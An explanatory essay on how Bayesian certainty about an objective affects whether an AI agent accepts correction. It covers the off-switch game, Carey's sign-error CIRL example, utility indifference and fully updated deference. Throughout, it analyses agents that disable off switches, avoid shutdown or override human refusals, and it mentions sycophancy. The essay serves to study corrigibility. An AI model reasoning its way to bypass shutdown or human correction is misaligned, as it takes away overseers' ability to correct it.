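# Certain Beliefs and Bayesian Updating: Can an AI Agent Revise an Objective It Gives Probability One?

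## Why a probability of one survives ordinary Bayesian updating

Bayesian updating is a method for changing degrees of belief when new evidence comes in. Researchers use it to describe how a rational agent would learn, and sometimes to build programs that learn that way. If an agent gives a claim a probability of exactly one and updates in the ordinary way, it will keep giving the claim that probability unless something happens to which it had given a probability of zero.

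An AI agent may be certain of a claim about its own objective, meaning whatever it acts to maximise. Suppose the designer got the objective wrong, but the agent is certain that this objective is right. Whether any later observation could lead the agent to correct the mistake depends on what "certain" means, on the updating rule, and on which observations the agent had thought possible.

### Credence and conditionalisation

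A credence is a degree of belief, measured as a probability from 0 to 1. An agent's prior is its set of credences before it receives some piece of evidence. Certainty, in the technical sense, is a credence of exactly 1, and an agent can be certain of something that is unproven or false.

The ordinary rule for changing credences is conditionalisation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* breaks it into two steps. The agent first sets its credence in every possibility that the evidence rules out to zero, then scales up the remaining credences by a common factor so that they sum to 1.

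An observer has a coin that is either fair or two-headed, and gives these possibilities credences of 0.9 and 0.1. The coin lands heads. The likelihood of a hypothesis is how probable it makes the evidence, here 0.5 for the fair coin and 1 for the two-headed one. Before the toss, "fair and heads" had a probability of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and "two-headed and heads" had 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. The toss rules out tails, so the remaining probabilities add up to 0.55. Dividing each by 0.55 gives new credences of about 0.82 for fair and 0.18 for two-headed. Nine more heads in a row would raise the credence in the two-headed coin above 0.99.

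Dividing in this way is an application of the ratio formula:

P(H given E) = P(H and E) / P(E), provided P(E) is above zero.

Here H is any hypothesis and E is the evidence. After learning E, the agent adopts P(H given E) as its new credence in H. Nothing forces a real person or machine to update this way. The usual defence of the rule is that an agent who plans to update differently will accept a series of bets that together guarantee a loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that this argument supports planning to follow the rule but leaves open whether the agent must carry out the plan after learning E.

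### The proof

Suppose an agent conditionalises and is certain of H.

1. P(H) = 1, so P(not-H) = 0, because the two must add up to 1.
2. "Not-H and E" is a special case of not-H and cannot be more probable than it. So P(not-H and E) = 0.
3. E comes about either with H or without it. So P(E) = P(H and E) + P(not-H and E) = P(H and E).
4. **If P(E) is above zero**, divide both sides by it: P(H given E) = P(H and E) / P(E) = 1.

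After the update the credence in H is still 1, so the same four lines apply to each later piece of evidence. An observer who starts out certain that the coin is fair will still be certain after a hundred heads in a row. The observer gave that run a probability of roughly one in 10^30, but line 4 requires only that the probability be above zero. Likewise, a credence of 0 stays at 0.

Bayes' theorem, which rearranges the ratio formula, makes it easier to see why updating leaves a probability of one unchanged. It multiplies the old credence in H by P(E given H) / P(E). *Lectures on Probability, Entropy, and Statistical Physics* (2008) gives a short derivation based on the fact that these two probabilities are equal for someone certain of H. Such a person gives no probability to any alternative to H, so P(E) is the same as P(E given H). Even if the evidence is very improbable given H, the old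 credence is multiplied by 1.

The proof depends on the condition in line 4. If P(E) is zero, the division is zero by zero and the proof stops at line 3. Rescorla (2024), in *Bayesian defeat of certainties*, argues that there is then no reason to expect the credence in H to stay at 1, and that a wider definition of conditional probability lets it fall. Evidence that strictly rules out a certainty always has a probability of zero. For example, an agent certain that a coin is two-headed must give tails a probability of zero, so if tails comes up, the theorem does not determine what the agent should believe next. The theorem covers evidence against a certainty only when that evidence does not strictly rule it out.

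Certainty about H also doesn't stop an agent from learning other things. The same lecture notes describe someone sure that Jupiter has no moons, who either doesn't look through the telescope or sees bright spots and dismisses them as an optical illusion. Invented numbers show why the second reaction is good Bayesian practice. Suppose the observer thinks there is a 1% chance that the telescope is faulty. A faulty telescope shows spots half the time, and a sound one shows them once in ten thousand views if there are no moons. After seeing spots, the observer should be about 98% confident that the telescope is faulty, while the mistaken belief that Jupiter has no moons keeps its probability of one.

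### Near-certainty is a different condition

Odds show clearly how "certain" differs from "almost certain". The odds of a rival hypothesis are its credence divided by the credence in the favourite. An agent updates by multiplying these odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation under the rival divided by its probability under the favourite.

If a rival hypothesis starts with a probability of one in a million and each observation favours it ten to one, six observations raise its odds to about even. Three more raise them to about a thousand to one in its favour. The ratios multiply this way only if the observations are independent given each hypothesis. A rival that starts at zero stays there however many observations favour it, because multiplying zero by ten still gives zero.

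| Rival's starting credence | After 6 observations | After 9 | After 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 50% | 99.9% | 99.9999% |
| One in a trillion | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 50% |
| Exactly zero | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the rival starts out a million times less likely, the agent needs only six more observations, because the number required grows with the logarithm of the starting odds. As Arbital's *Empirical probabilities are not exactly 0 or 1* explains, a credence of exactly 0 or 1 is infinitely far out on this logarithmic scale, so no finite amount of finite-strength evidence can move an agent to or from it. An agent with an extreme prior short of certainty may also never change its mind in practice if it has few chances to observe, but only because it gets too little evidence.

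### Cromwell's rule

The statistician Dennis Lindley thought that Bayesians should forbid such priors. The usual axioms allow them, so Lindley (1980), in *The Bayesian Approach to Statistics*, proposed an extra requirement that if a quantity can take only finitely many values, none of them should be given a probability of zero. He called it Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 begged the Church of Scotland to think it possible that it might be mistaken. Lindley exempted logic and mathematics. There is nothing wrong, for example, with being certain of the millionth digit of pi once a long and accurate calculation has settled it.

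Lindley's best-known illustration comes from his textbook *Making Decisions*, and Statistics How To's *Cromwell's Rule* reproduces the passage. He advised leaving a little probability, even one in a million, for the moon being made of green cheese. Otherwise, an army of astronauts returning with samples of the cheese "will leave you unmoved".

Keeping that sliver of probability is cheap. Lindley showed that if a model has only a small probability ε of being false, predictions that take the model for granted differ from the full predictions by less than 2ε. An agent can therefore work with its favourite model nearly all the time and still hold something back. (A decision with enormous stakes could turn on the difference, but most do not.)

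Cromwell's rule is hard to obey because it constrains the probabilities an agent gives to hypotheses but does not supply the hypotheses, so a prior can leave out possibilities that no one meant to exclude. Lindley imagines a scientist watching a long string of zeros and ones who is sure that each digit is an independent toss of a fair coin. After a hundred zeros, this scientist still gives a one probability 1/2 on the next toss. If the scientist instead treats the chance of a one as unknown and spreads some credence over every possible value, they can learn from a run of zeros. But after a strictly alternating string they will again predict the next digit at about 1/2, even though the pattern is obvious. A model in which each digit depends on the previous one fixes that problem but fails on a string of repeated triplets, such as 011011.

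Philosophers discuss a close relative of the rule called Regularity, which requires a credence above zero for every logically consistent claim. This requirement is hard to defend when there are infinitely many possibilities. Someone who spreads credence evenly over all possible biases of a coin gives "the bias is exactly 0.5" a credence of zero, and that doesn't seem irrational. For continuous quantities, Lindley asked only that the probability density never be zero, so that every interval of values, however narrow, has some probability.

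### Evidence becomes a certainty too

An agent whose prior satisfies Cromwell's rule breaks the rule when it conditionalises on new evidence. P(E given E) is 1, so an agent that conditionalises on E becomes certain of E. By the proof above, it remains certain whatever it learns next, provided that what it learns had a probability above zero. The handbook chapter *Conditionalization* notes that an agent cannot both conditionalise and keep to Regularity at every stage of an inquiry.

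Rescorla gives the example of a scientist who conditionalises on the outcome of an experiment and later finds that a laboratory assistant had misreported the measurement. If all later evidence has positive probability, conditionalising on it can never lower the scientist's probability for the first result below one. Conditionalisation also can't account for forgetting. A man who is certain at dinner that he is eating spaghetti may have no idea a year later what he ate that night.

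Richard Jeffrey's answer was to drop the assumption that evidence arrives as a certainty. A glimpse of a cloth in poor light might raise the credence that it is green to 0.7 and leave 0.3 for blue. Jeffrey's rule works out the new credence in any H as a weighted average:

new P(H) = 0.7 × old P(H given green) + 0.3 × old P(H given blue).

This creates no new certainties, but it doesn't remove old ones either. If the agent was already certain of H, and both colours had positive probability, then both conditional credences on the right are 1 and so is their average. Jeffrey's rule therefore helps only an agent that has avoided certainty so far.

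### Two ways to be certain of an objective

People who call a machine certain of its objective may mean either of two quite different designs, and the theorem applies to only one.

In standard decision theory, an agent has credences about the world and a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible outcome. It chooses the act with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability given the act. Evidence changes the probabilities but not the utilities. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, observe that standard frameworks allow for uncertainty about facts while assuming fixed values. For example, a chess program that scores a win as 1 and a loss as 0 can learn a great deal about its opponent, but nothing it learns bears on whether winning is the right thing to want. The program is "certain" of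 its objective only in a figurative sense, because it has no credence on that question. No rule for updating beliefs, including Jeffrey's, can revise a fixed utility function, because there is no prior or likelihood for the rule to use.

Such an objective can still change by means other than conditionalising on evidence. A programmer can overwrite it. London and Mohseni model agents who refine their values by reflection, like an arborist and a baker who quarrel over a rare orange until they realise that one wants the seeds and the other the rind. In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) mentions treating a machine whose values change as a series of separate agents.

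In the other design, the agent has beliefs about what its objective is. According to the LessWrong entry *Value learning*, Daniel Dewey proposed in 2011 that an agent be given a pool of possible utility functions, each with a probability, instead of a single fixed function. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) works out a version in which the agent has one set of beliefs about how the world behaves and another about which utility function is the true one, and treats its rewards as evidence about the latter. Such an agent is certain of its objective when it gives one candidate a credence of literally 1, so the theorem applies to it. Certainty has the same meaning in the off-switch game, a formal model of a robot that a human may want to switch off.

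*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of a child who wants to know whether to become a banker or a doctor and asks a parent, whose answer settles the matter. If instead each parent is wrong one time in ten, independently of the other, a child who starts out 99% sure of banking drops to about 92% after hearing "doctor" from one parent and to 55% after hearing it from both. A child who starts out certain of banking stays certain after hearing "doctor" from both, and concludes that both are wrong. Bayes' theorem still applies here because the child gave each parent a 0.1 probability of answering "doctor". If the parents are infallible, the child gave that answer a probability of zero, and the theorem no longer applies.

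The example also needs the assumption that the right answer depends only on the environment and that the child cannot influence it. Armstrong and colleagues show that learning an objective resembles Bayesian updating under these conditions. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", and the first answer decides the career, then the child can choose the objective by choosing whom to ask first.

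An agent with beliefs about its objective can behave exactly like one with a built-in objective, such as the chess program. The first agent weights each candidate utility function by its credence, so when one candidate has all the weight, the sum reduces to that function alone. A designer could have kept this agent open to correction by evidence by giving it a less extreme prior, but the chess program has no such prior to adjust.

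Even an agent that is unsure of its objective has a fixed view of how that objective depends on the facts. In *Moral uncertainty*, Yudkowsky analyses an "uncertain utility function" as a single higher-level function that takes different values in different possible worlds, together with beliefs about which world is actual. His example is an agent for which eating cake is worth 8 if Lee Harvey Oswald shot John F. Kennedy and 10 if Kennedy shot Oswald. This agent has a reason to study history, and what it finds will change its estimate of the value of cake, but no finding could lead it to doubt that the value depends on who shot whom.

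## A robot that is certain of its objective and can be switched off

A robot that has beliefs about its objective can treat a person's attempt to stop it as evidence that it has the objective wrong. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) worked out when such a robot would leave its off switch alone. As their co-author Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A robot can rarely achieve a goal while it is off, so it can have a reason to interfere with the switch even without a survival instinct.

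### The game

The players are a human and a robot whose goal is to maximise the human's utility. The robot is considering an action. The human knows how much utility, U, the action would bring but cannot write down a utility function for the robot to read, so the robot has only credences about U. The robot moves first. It can act at once, bypassing the human (for example, by disabling the switch). It can defer, which means announcing the action and waiting while the human decides whether to press the switch. Or it can switch itself off.

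| Robot's move | Payoff if the human would allow the action | Payoff if the human would press the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | U | U |
| Defer | U | 0 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Both players try to maximize the human's utility. The robot bypasses the human only if it expects the human to be better off that way.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) works through an example of Russell's. Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from -40 to 60, so booking at once is worth 10 on average. If Rob defers to Alice, there is a 60% chance that she wants the hotel and approves, in which case the booking is worth 30 on average, and a 40% chance that she refuses and gets 0. Deferring is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18 on average. It is worth 8 more than booking at once because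 Alice would stop the bad bookings, which have a 40% chance of arising and an average value of -20.

Rob still gains by deferring when it is fairly sure that Alice wants the hotel. If the range runs from -10 to 90, Rob is 90% confident that she does. Booking at once is worth 40, and deferring is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the robot's incentive to defer, Δ, as the value of deferring minus the value of the better alternative:

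Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0).

E is the expected value under the robot's credences, and π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action worth U. In this model, a rational human allows the action when U is zero or more and switches the robot off when U is negative. By the paper's Theorem 1, if the human is rational, Δ is never negative, and it is positive if the robot gives nonzero probability to both positive and negative values of U.

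The proof starts from the fact that deferring to a rational human keeps every positive value of U and replaces every negative value with zero. Deferring is therefore better than acting at once by the expected harm that the human prevents, and better than switching off by the expected benefit of the actions that the human allows. Δ is the smaller of these two gains. In the first hotel case they are 8 and 18, so Δ is 8.

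The theorem requires the human's decision to depend on U. If the human pressed the switch at random, deferring would give the robot U some of the time and 0 the rest. A mixture of two payoffs is never better than the larger one, so a robot that believes the human chooses at random has nothing to gain by deferring.

### When information is worth nothing

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their theorem to a result that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. Good was answering a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer, which Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, retells. Someone betting on a horse can work out its chance of winning from a little evidence or from a lot. If both calculations are correct, why prefer the one based on more evidence? Good proved that an agent who maximises expected utility and will update by conditionalisation never expects to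 do worse by making a free observation before choosing. (Frank Ramsey had proved a version in the 1920s without publishing it, and Janina Hosiasson published a related argument in 1931.)

For each act j and each possible result k of the observation, let g(k, j) be the probability of k multiplied by the expected utility of j given k. An agent that chooses now must pick one act for all results. An agent that looks first can pick the best act for each result separately, and this can't give a lower total:

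Σₖ maxⱼ g(k, j) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ g(k, j).

In the first hotel case, booking contributes 18 if Alice would approve and −8 if she would refuse, while not booking contributes 0 either way. Choosing now gives the larger of 18 − 8 and 0, which is 10. Choosing after hearing from Alice gives 18 + 0, which is 18.

In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms explains that the observation is worth nothing when either the agent is already certain what the result will be or every possible result would lead it to choose the same act. An agent that is certain of everything its choice depends on is always in this position. By the proof in the previous section, no result with a positive probability can change those certainties, so the expected utility of each act stays the same, and so does the agent's choice. Such an agent has no reason to pay or wait for information.

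To have nothing to learn from the human, the robot must be certain of the objective and also of how well the action serves it. A robot might be sure that Alice cares only about a good night's sleep but not know that the hotel is above a nightclub. It would then learn something about the hotel from her refusal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out in a footnote that a robot can know the human's utility function exactly and still choose something the human knows to be disastrous, because it lacks a fact that the human has.

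### A robot certain that the booking is worth 40

Their Corollary 1 is about a robot with this stronger kind of certainty, meaning that it puts all its credence on a single value of U. For this robot, deferring is optimal only if the human is rational.

Suppose Rob is certain that the booking is worth 40 to Alice, and also thinks that she wrongly refuses good proposals 5% of the time. Deferring is worth 0.95 × 40 = 38 and booking at once is worth 40, so Rob books. No bad booking is possible by Rob's lights, and the only thing Alice can do with the switch is make a mistake. (If Rob were certain that the booking was worth −40, it would switch itself off, since Alice might approve by mistake.)

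Suppose someone makes Rob ask anyway, and Alice refuses. Rob had given a refusal a probability of 0.05, so its credence that the booking is worth 40 stays at 1. It concludes that Alice has made a mistake, and it will conclude the same however many times she refuses.

If Rob is certain that Alice never errs, deferring and booking at once are both worth exactly 40. Rob then has no reason to disable the switch or to protect it, and even a slight disadvantage to waiting would make booking at once the better choice. Rob also gives a refusal a probability of zero. If Alice refuses anyway, the ratio formula does not define Rob's updated beliefs, and what Rob should believe depends on how it handles evidence it had thought impossible.

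A robot is sometimes right to ignore its human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and think it would be irresponsible of the car to show the toddler a big red off switch. Unlike the toddler, the car knows what it should do. But a robot whose certainty is misplaced would make the same calculation, so the robot can't tell from the calculation whether its certainty is justified.

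### Humans who make mistakes

Most robots will be less sure than this, and most humans make some mistakes. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, calculate the value of each move for any belief about U and any rate of human error. Rearranging their result gives a simple test. The robot should prefer deferring to acting at once if

P(harmful) × P(human stops it) × average harm > P(beneficial) × P(human wrongly stops it) × average benefit.

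For a robot certain that its action is beneficial, the left side is zero. It will defer only if the right side is zero too.

Neth uses the more confident version of the hotel example to show how small an error rate is enough to stop Rob from asking. Suppose Alice's answer is misleading with a small probability ε, whether or not she wants the hotel. She may be lying or deceiving herself, or Rob may mishear. The left side is 0.1 × (1 − ε) × 5 and the right side is 0.9 × ε × 45. The two sides are equal when ε is about 1.2%, and Rob books without asking when ε is higher.

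This is compatible with Good's theorem because Good's agent hears the result and then chooses for itself, while an agent that defers gives up the choice. At the 2% error rate Neth considers, Rob is willing to hear Alice's answer but not to defer to it. Deferring is worth slightly less than 40, while hearing her answer and then choosing is worth exactly 40, because Rob will book the hotel regardless of her answer. After a refusal, Rob is about 84% confident that she doesn't want the hotel, but it still books because she would gain 45 on average if she does want it and lose only 5 if she doesn't.

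By the same test, a nearly certain robot can act just like a certain one. If the possible harm and benefit are the same size, and the human errs equally often in both directions, the robot defers only if it is more likely to be wrong than the human is. A robot with a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong will therefore bypass a human who errs once in a thousand times, as a certain robot would. A few refusals from the human would change the nearly certain robot's mind but not the certain robot's, though it never gets those refusals if it acts without asking.

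*The Off-Switch Game* already allows for human error. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider a "noisily rational" human, who is more likely to make a mistake when less is at stake, and a robot whose credences about U form a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². Their Theorem 2 gives the incentive as

Δ = σ² × E[slope of π] − |μ| × P(correction).

The slope of π measures how strongly the human's decision responds to U. A correction happens when the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot expects to gain because corrections depend on U, and the second is what it would expect to lose if they were unrelated to U. As the variance shrinks towards zero, the first term disappears, leaving only the expected loss from being overruled.

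A robot can also be too uncertain about its objective. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider a designer who builds a robot for unknown customers. The robot produces the most value for them when it is exactly as uncertain as the evidence warrants. Extra uncertainty strengthens its incentive to defer but makes it less useful, and the more actions it can choose from, the more usefulness it loses.

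Neth accepts that a robot with a reasonable prior is behaving as it should when it refuses to defer to an unreliable human. But designers were drawn to uncertain robots because they did not know how to write down the right utility function, and the right prior over utility functions may be just as hard to write down. Rare failures could also matter a great deal. Russell imagines a plan to stop climate change that permanently turns the sky orange, and a robot that is confident enough in such a plan might carry it out without asking.

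This is a good objection to anyone who wants a guarantee, but a weaker one to the claim that uncertainty gives a robot a reason to defer. In the first hotel case, where Rob's credences range over values from -40 to 60, Alice could by the same test mislead Rob up to about 31% of the time before Rob would stop asking. The 1.2% figure is low because Rob was already confident and had little to lose. A designer who can keep the robot's uncertainty realistic can tolerate a lot of human error, though, as Neth says, this again depends on getting the prior right.

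### A robot that doubts its own updating

Neth's other main objection concerns the robot's view of itself. Good's proof assumes that the agent is certain it will conditionalise on whatever it learns. Skyrms imagines a case where this assumption fails. You are a prisoner of Khan, who is about to put a worm in your brain that will make you update on the opposite of whatever you observe. If someone offers you a free experiment, you should turn it down.

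Neth thinks that a sophisticated AI agent would have some doubt about whether it will conditionalise. Exact conditionalisation is NP-hard, and no one knows a fast general method for NP-hard problems, so real machines will at best approximate it. They can also malfunction. For any such doubt, however small, there is some situation in which the agent does better by refusing free information. Agents that don't maximise expected utility may refuse it too. For example, an agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes may avoid evidence because it could be misleading.

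This objection matters only if the robot processes the human's answer and then chooses for itself. If pressing the switch cuts the power, the robot's updating has no effect on what happens next. Even if a small doubt matters in some situation, it may not matter in many. Misleading signals seem the more serious problem, because people often misstate their preferences.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

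In recent versions of the game that change the human, the messages or the number of players, the robot still defers because it is uncertain. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) let the human send the robot a list of preferences, from which the robot learns a utility function with a standard machine learning method. In their example, the robot learns how much butter someone likes in a risotto from their choices between pairs of recipes. The human sometimes picks the worse of two similar recipes. They show that, with such a human, a robot will refrain from disabling its off switch only if it is uncertain about the human's utility.

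*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) adds an adversary. If the human is sure to choose rationally, any uncertainty about which of the relevant payoffs is larger gives the robot a reason to ask, whatever the adversary does. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) instead includes a shutdown command among the human's messages and treats it as an emergency stop, whose value doesn't depend on the task the robot is helping with.

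*The Veto Variable* (2026) treats human override as a cost to any agent that regards its goal as settled, whatever the goal is. It exempts agents that are uncertain of their objective for good reason and correctly regard humans as the source of information about it, but adds that this exemption is fragile because the agent may have other ways to get the same information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had named this as an important limitation of their own model, the off-switch game, in which the robot can learn only from the human's decision. With other sources available, the robot might disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide.

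### After the robot has learned all it can

Yudkowsky made this possibility into a general objection, which Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* sets out. In the example, an AI gives each of three utility functions a 1/3 probability of being the true one. No single outcome scores well on all three. The AI also believes that humans, if left alone, will pursue something close to the true function, though less skilfully than it could. It begins to act on the first function and sees its programmers heading for the shutdown button. It concludes that the first function is wrong and now gives the other two a probability of 1/2 each.

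Suppose the best possible outcome scores 100 by the true function, a compromise between the two remaining functions scores 50 by either, and humans left alone would reach 60. If the AI must choose between pursuing one of the functions, compromising and shutting down, it should shut down. Pursuing one function is no better than compromising if an outcome that is ideal by that function is worthless by the other. But Arbital adds another option. The AI can avoid being shut down, study the humans until it knows which function is true, and then pursue that function, which would score close to 100.

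Designers can't easily prevent this problem by making the true function impossible to learn. The AI is willing to shut down only because it thinks that what humans do depends on which function is true, and if so, it can learn the function by watching them. The problem can also appear before the AI finishes learning, because an AI that expects human correction to stop being useful to it has a reason to protect itself now.

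The AI may end up giving one utility function a 70% probability and another 30%, with no observation left that could change those probabilities. It is still uncertain, but it will act on the weighted average of the two as if that average were a fixed utility function. Information is again worth nothing to it, because no result it expects to get would change what it does.

Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives a cruder example and prints an exchange between Russell and Yudkowsky. An AI wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour but is unsure which colour that is. The humans say they want to switch it off, and that it would be wise to agree because it doesn't know the colour. It asks them for the colour, and once they answer "red", it needs nothing more from them.

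Russell replied that an AI could reach this state only if its designers had given zero probability to everything that people want, which they should never do. He also argued that "keep observing" is itself an action, so unless it is guaranteed to be harmless, the AI has a reason to propose it and let the human object. He added that if the AI's final view of human utility were off by only 0.1%, people would still get at least 99.9% of what they could have had.

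Yudkowsky answered that any learning rule people know how to state would end up far from human values. No one would need to switch off an AI with a perfect rule, but an AI with a faulty rule would still not let anyone correct it. Astral Codex Ten concludes that the disagreement is ultimately about whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human utility that nothing can correct.

Russell's point about observing holds as long as the AI expects to learn something from a refusal. After that, the AI is in much the same position as Rob when it was certain that the booking was worth 40. If its prior included the truth and people's behaviour was enough to pick the truth out, then it has learned the right objective and does little harm by not deferring. But people want an off switch in case they have made a mistake, and the prior itself may be mistaken, since a set of candidate objectives can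 easily leave out the true one. Uncertainty therefore makes a robot correctable while it is learning, but gives much less protection against a mistake in how it learns.

### Wanting as a kind of believing

Yudkowsky's AI still has one fixed desire, which is to maximise whatever utility function its prior and the evidence pick out. In *Desire as belief* (1988), the philosopher David Lewis argued against the idea that an agent could do without such a desire and simply want each thing to the extent that it believes the thing to be good. He defended the view, associated with David Hume, that desires alone move us to act and beliefs only tell us how to satisfy them.

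In *Desire-as-belief revisited*, Bradley and List (2009) restate Lewis's argument. Suppose that your desire for something always equals your credence that it is good, and that learning it is true doesn't change how much you want it. Then your credence that it is good must be the same whether or not you assume it is true. Ordinary updating can break this rule. Say you are unsure whether you will move to the coast and whether moving would be good, and you give each of the four combinations a probability of 1/4. You then learn something that rules out only the combination in which you move and moving is good. The other three now have a probability of 1/3 each, so your credence that moving is good is 1/3, but on the assumption that you move it is 0. In *Desire Beyond Belief*, Hájek and Pettit (2004) describe anyone who keeps the idea that desire equals this credence as "epistemically paralysed",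 because they can't change their mind by the Bayesian rules.

This argument does not apply to the robot in the off-switch game. The robot has a fixed desire to maximise the human's utility and ordinary beliefs about what would maximise it, which is the combination Lewis defended.

Bradley and List reply that the troublesome evidence mixes facts with values. If an agent treats purely factual and purely evaluative claims as independent, learning facts never breaks the rule. If it treats them as correlated, they see no reason why learning that something is true should leave the desire for it unchanged. Only the second reply is available to an agent that has to learn its objective from human behaviour. If it treated facts and values as independent, seeing someone reach for the off switch, which is a purely factual observation, could not change its beliefs about what is good.

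## A robot that is uncertain, but only among wrong objectives

The robot in the off-switch game defers because it thinks its action might do harm. A robot can be unsure about many things and still rule out harm if every objective it considers contains the same mistake. It will ask questions and learn from the answers, but it is wrongly certain that the right objective is on its list.

### A sign error

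*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) illustrates this with a small game. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is a family of models in which a human and a robot share an objective that only the human knows. In the game, the robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The risky action is therefore worth either 2 or −50. The human knows θ and orders one of the actions. The robot treats the order as evidence about θ, assuming that the human gives the best order more than 99% of the time and a random one otherwise. If the robot has the right formula and hears "safe", it concludes that θ is almost certainly 1 and plays safe.

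In 10% of cases, however, a programming error flips the sign, and the robot believes that the risky action is worth 2 + 52θ. This robot doesn't know θ either. It thinks the risky action is worth 2 or 54, and since both are more than 1, it takes the risky action whatever it believes about θ and whatever the human orders. When θ is 1, the human loses 50. This happens 5% of the time, which lowers the expected value of the game by 2.5. Even if everything goes as well as possible in the other 95% of cases, the game is worth about −1 to the human.

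Giving the human a shutdown command doesn't help if the robot can decide whether to follow it. Shutting down is worth 0, and by the faulty robot's formula carrying on is worth at least 2. The robot can therefore only interpret a shutdown order as a random slip, and a slip is just as likely when θ is 0 as when it is 1, so the order doesn't change the robot's credences about θ. The robot has applied Bayes' theorem correctly. Both of its hypotheses imply that the risky action is worth at least 2, so it gives that claim probability one, and updating on an order that had positive probability cannot change this.

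Carey chose the numbers to make the failure severe. At an error rate of 1%, the same game would be worth about 1.25 to the human. The example shows that uncertainty about θ does not protect against an error in the formula that contains θ. It does not show how often such errors occur.

### Hard-coding the shutdown

Designers could instead build the robot so that it always obeys a shutdown order, whatever it believes. The human can then order the safe action and shut the robot down if it takes the risky one. A working robot yields 1 and a faulty one yields 0, so the expected value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

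This works only if the robot can't avoid the situation where people can shut it down. Carey gives four variants in which the robot can avoid that situation.

| Variant | What the faulty robot does | Value to the human |
|---|---|---|
| The detour is free | Takes it, because a human might order a shutdown by mistake | Negative |
| The detour is free, and shutting down earns the robot 100 | Shuts down, but so does a working robot | 0 |
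| Shutting down earns what the robot expected from carrying on, and the detour costs 0.01 | Lets people shut it down | 0.9 |
| The same, but the detour earns 0.01 | Takes the detour | Negative |

The last two variants use Armstrong's proposal of utility indifference, which compensates the robot for whatever it loses by shutting down. Whether this works here depends on a hundredth of a unit, which the robot could easily gain from the detour, for example by finding another use for the button's parts. Designers could try to keep the robot exactly indifferent at every step, but then its objective would no longer determine what it does. If the human broke the ties, the robot would defer whenever a shutdown was possible, so there would be little point in making it autonomous.

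### Where belief goes when the truth is missing

Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time, but an agent considers only two possibilities, 20% and 40%, and gives each a credence of 0.5. Ten tosses produce nine heads and a tail. Each head favours 40% by two to one and the tail favours 20% by four to three, so the combined odds are 2⁹ × 3/4 = 384 to 1 for 40%. The agent is now 99.7% confident in the 40% hypothesis and expects the next toss to be tails.

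As it sees more tosses, its credence that the chance of heads is 40% approaches one, but its probability for heads on the next toss never rises above 0.4. It was certain from the start that the coin favours tails, and no finite run of tosses can change that, because both hypotheses give every such run a positive probability.

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that, under certain conditions, an agent's credence ends up confined to a set of hypotheses that depends on the model, the support of the prior and the process that produces the data. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, showed for a much broader class of models that credence collects near the hypotheses with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. This divergence measures how quickly, on average,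 the data count against a hypothesis compared with the truth. For the coin, it is about 0.55 per toss for the 40% hypothesis and 1.15 for the 20% one. The true hypothesis has a divergence of 0 but is not among those the agent considers.

Berk also showed that credence may never settle. Suppose a coin is fair, but an agent considers only the hypotheses that it lands heads 25% of the time and that it lands heads 75% of the time. The two are equally wrong, and each toss shifts the odds between them by a factor of three. A surplus of ten heads is not unusual after 100 tosses, and it makes the agent favour 75% by about 59,000 to 1. If tails later lead by ten, the agent becomes just as confident in 25%. It may change its mind readily, but it cannot learn that the coin is fair because it does not allow that possibility.

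### Acting on the least bad hypothesis

The hypothesis that survives updating is the one that predicts the data least badly, but maximising it can still have terrible results. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) treats a learned reward as a weighted average of what people really find acceptable and a spurious feature that their recorded preferences also happened to favour. A system that optimises this average moves towards high-scoring outputs, which may contain a lot of the spurious feature. In one of the paper's examples, the reward looks predictive during training, yet optimising it makes acceptable answers rarer.

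An agent's actions also affect which data it sees. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (2014) extended Berk's idea to this case. It looks for behaviour that is optimal under the hypothesis that best fits the data that behaviour produces. Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, apply this to sycophancy, AI systems' tendency to agree with users who are wrong. Their model agent wants approval and can either agree or give an honest correction. In every hypothesis it considers, the approval rates for the two add up to 100%, so it can't represent a user who usually approves of both.

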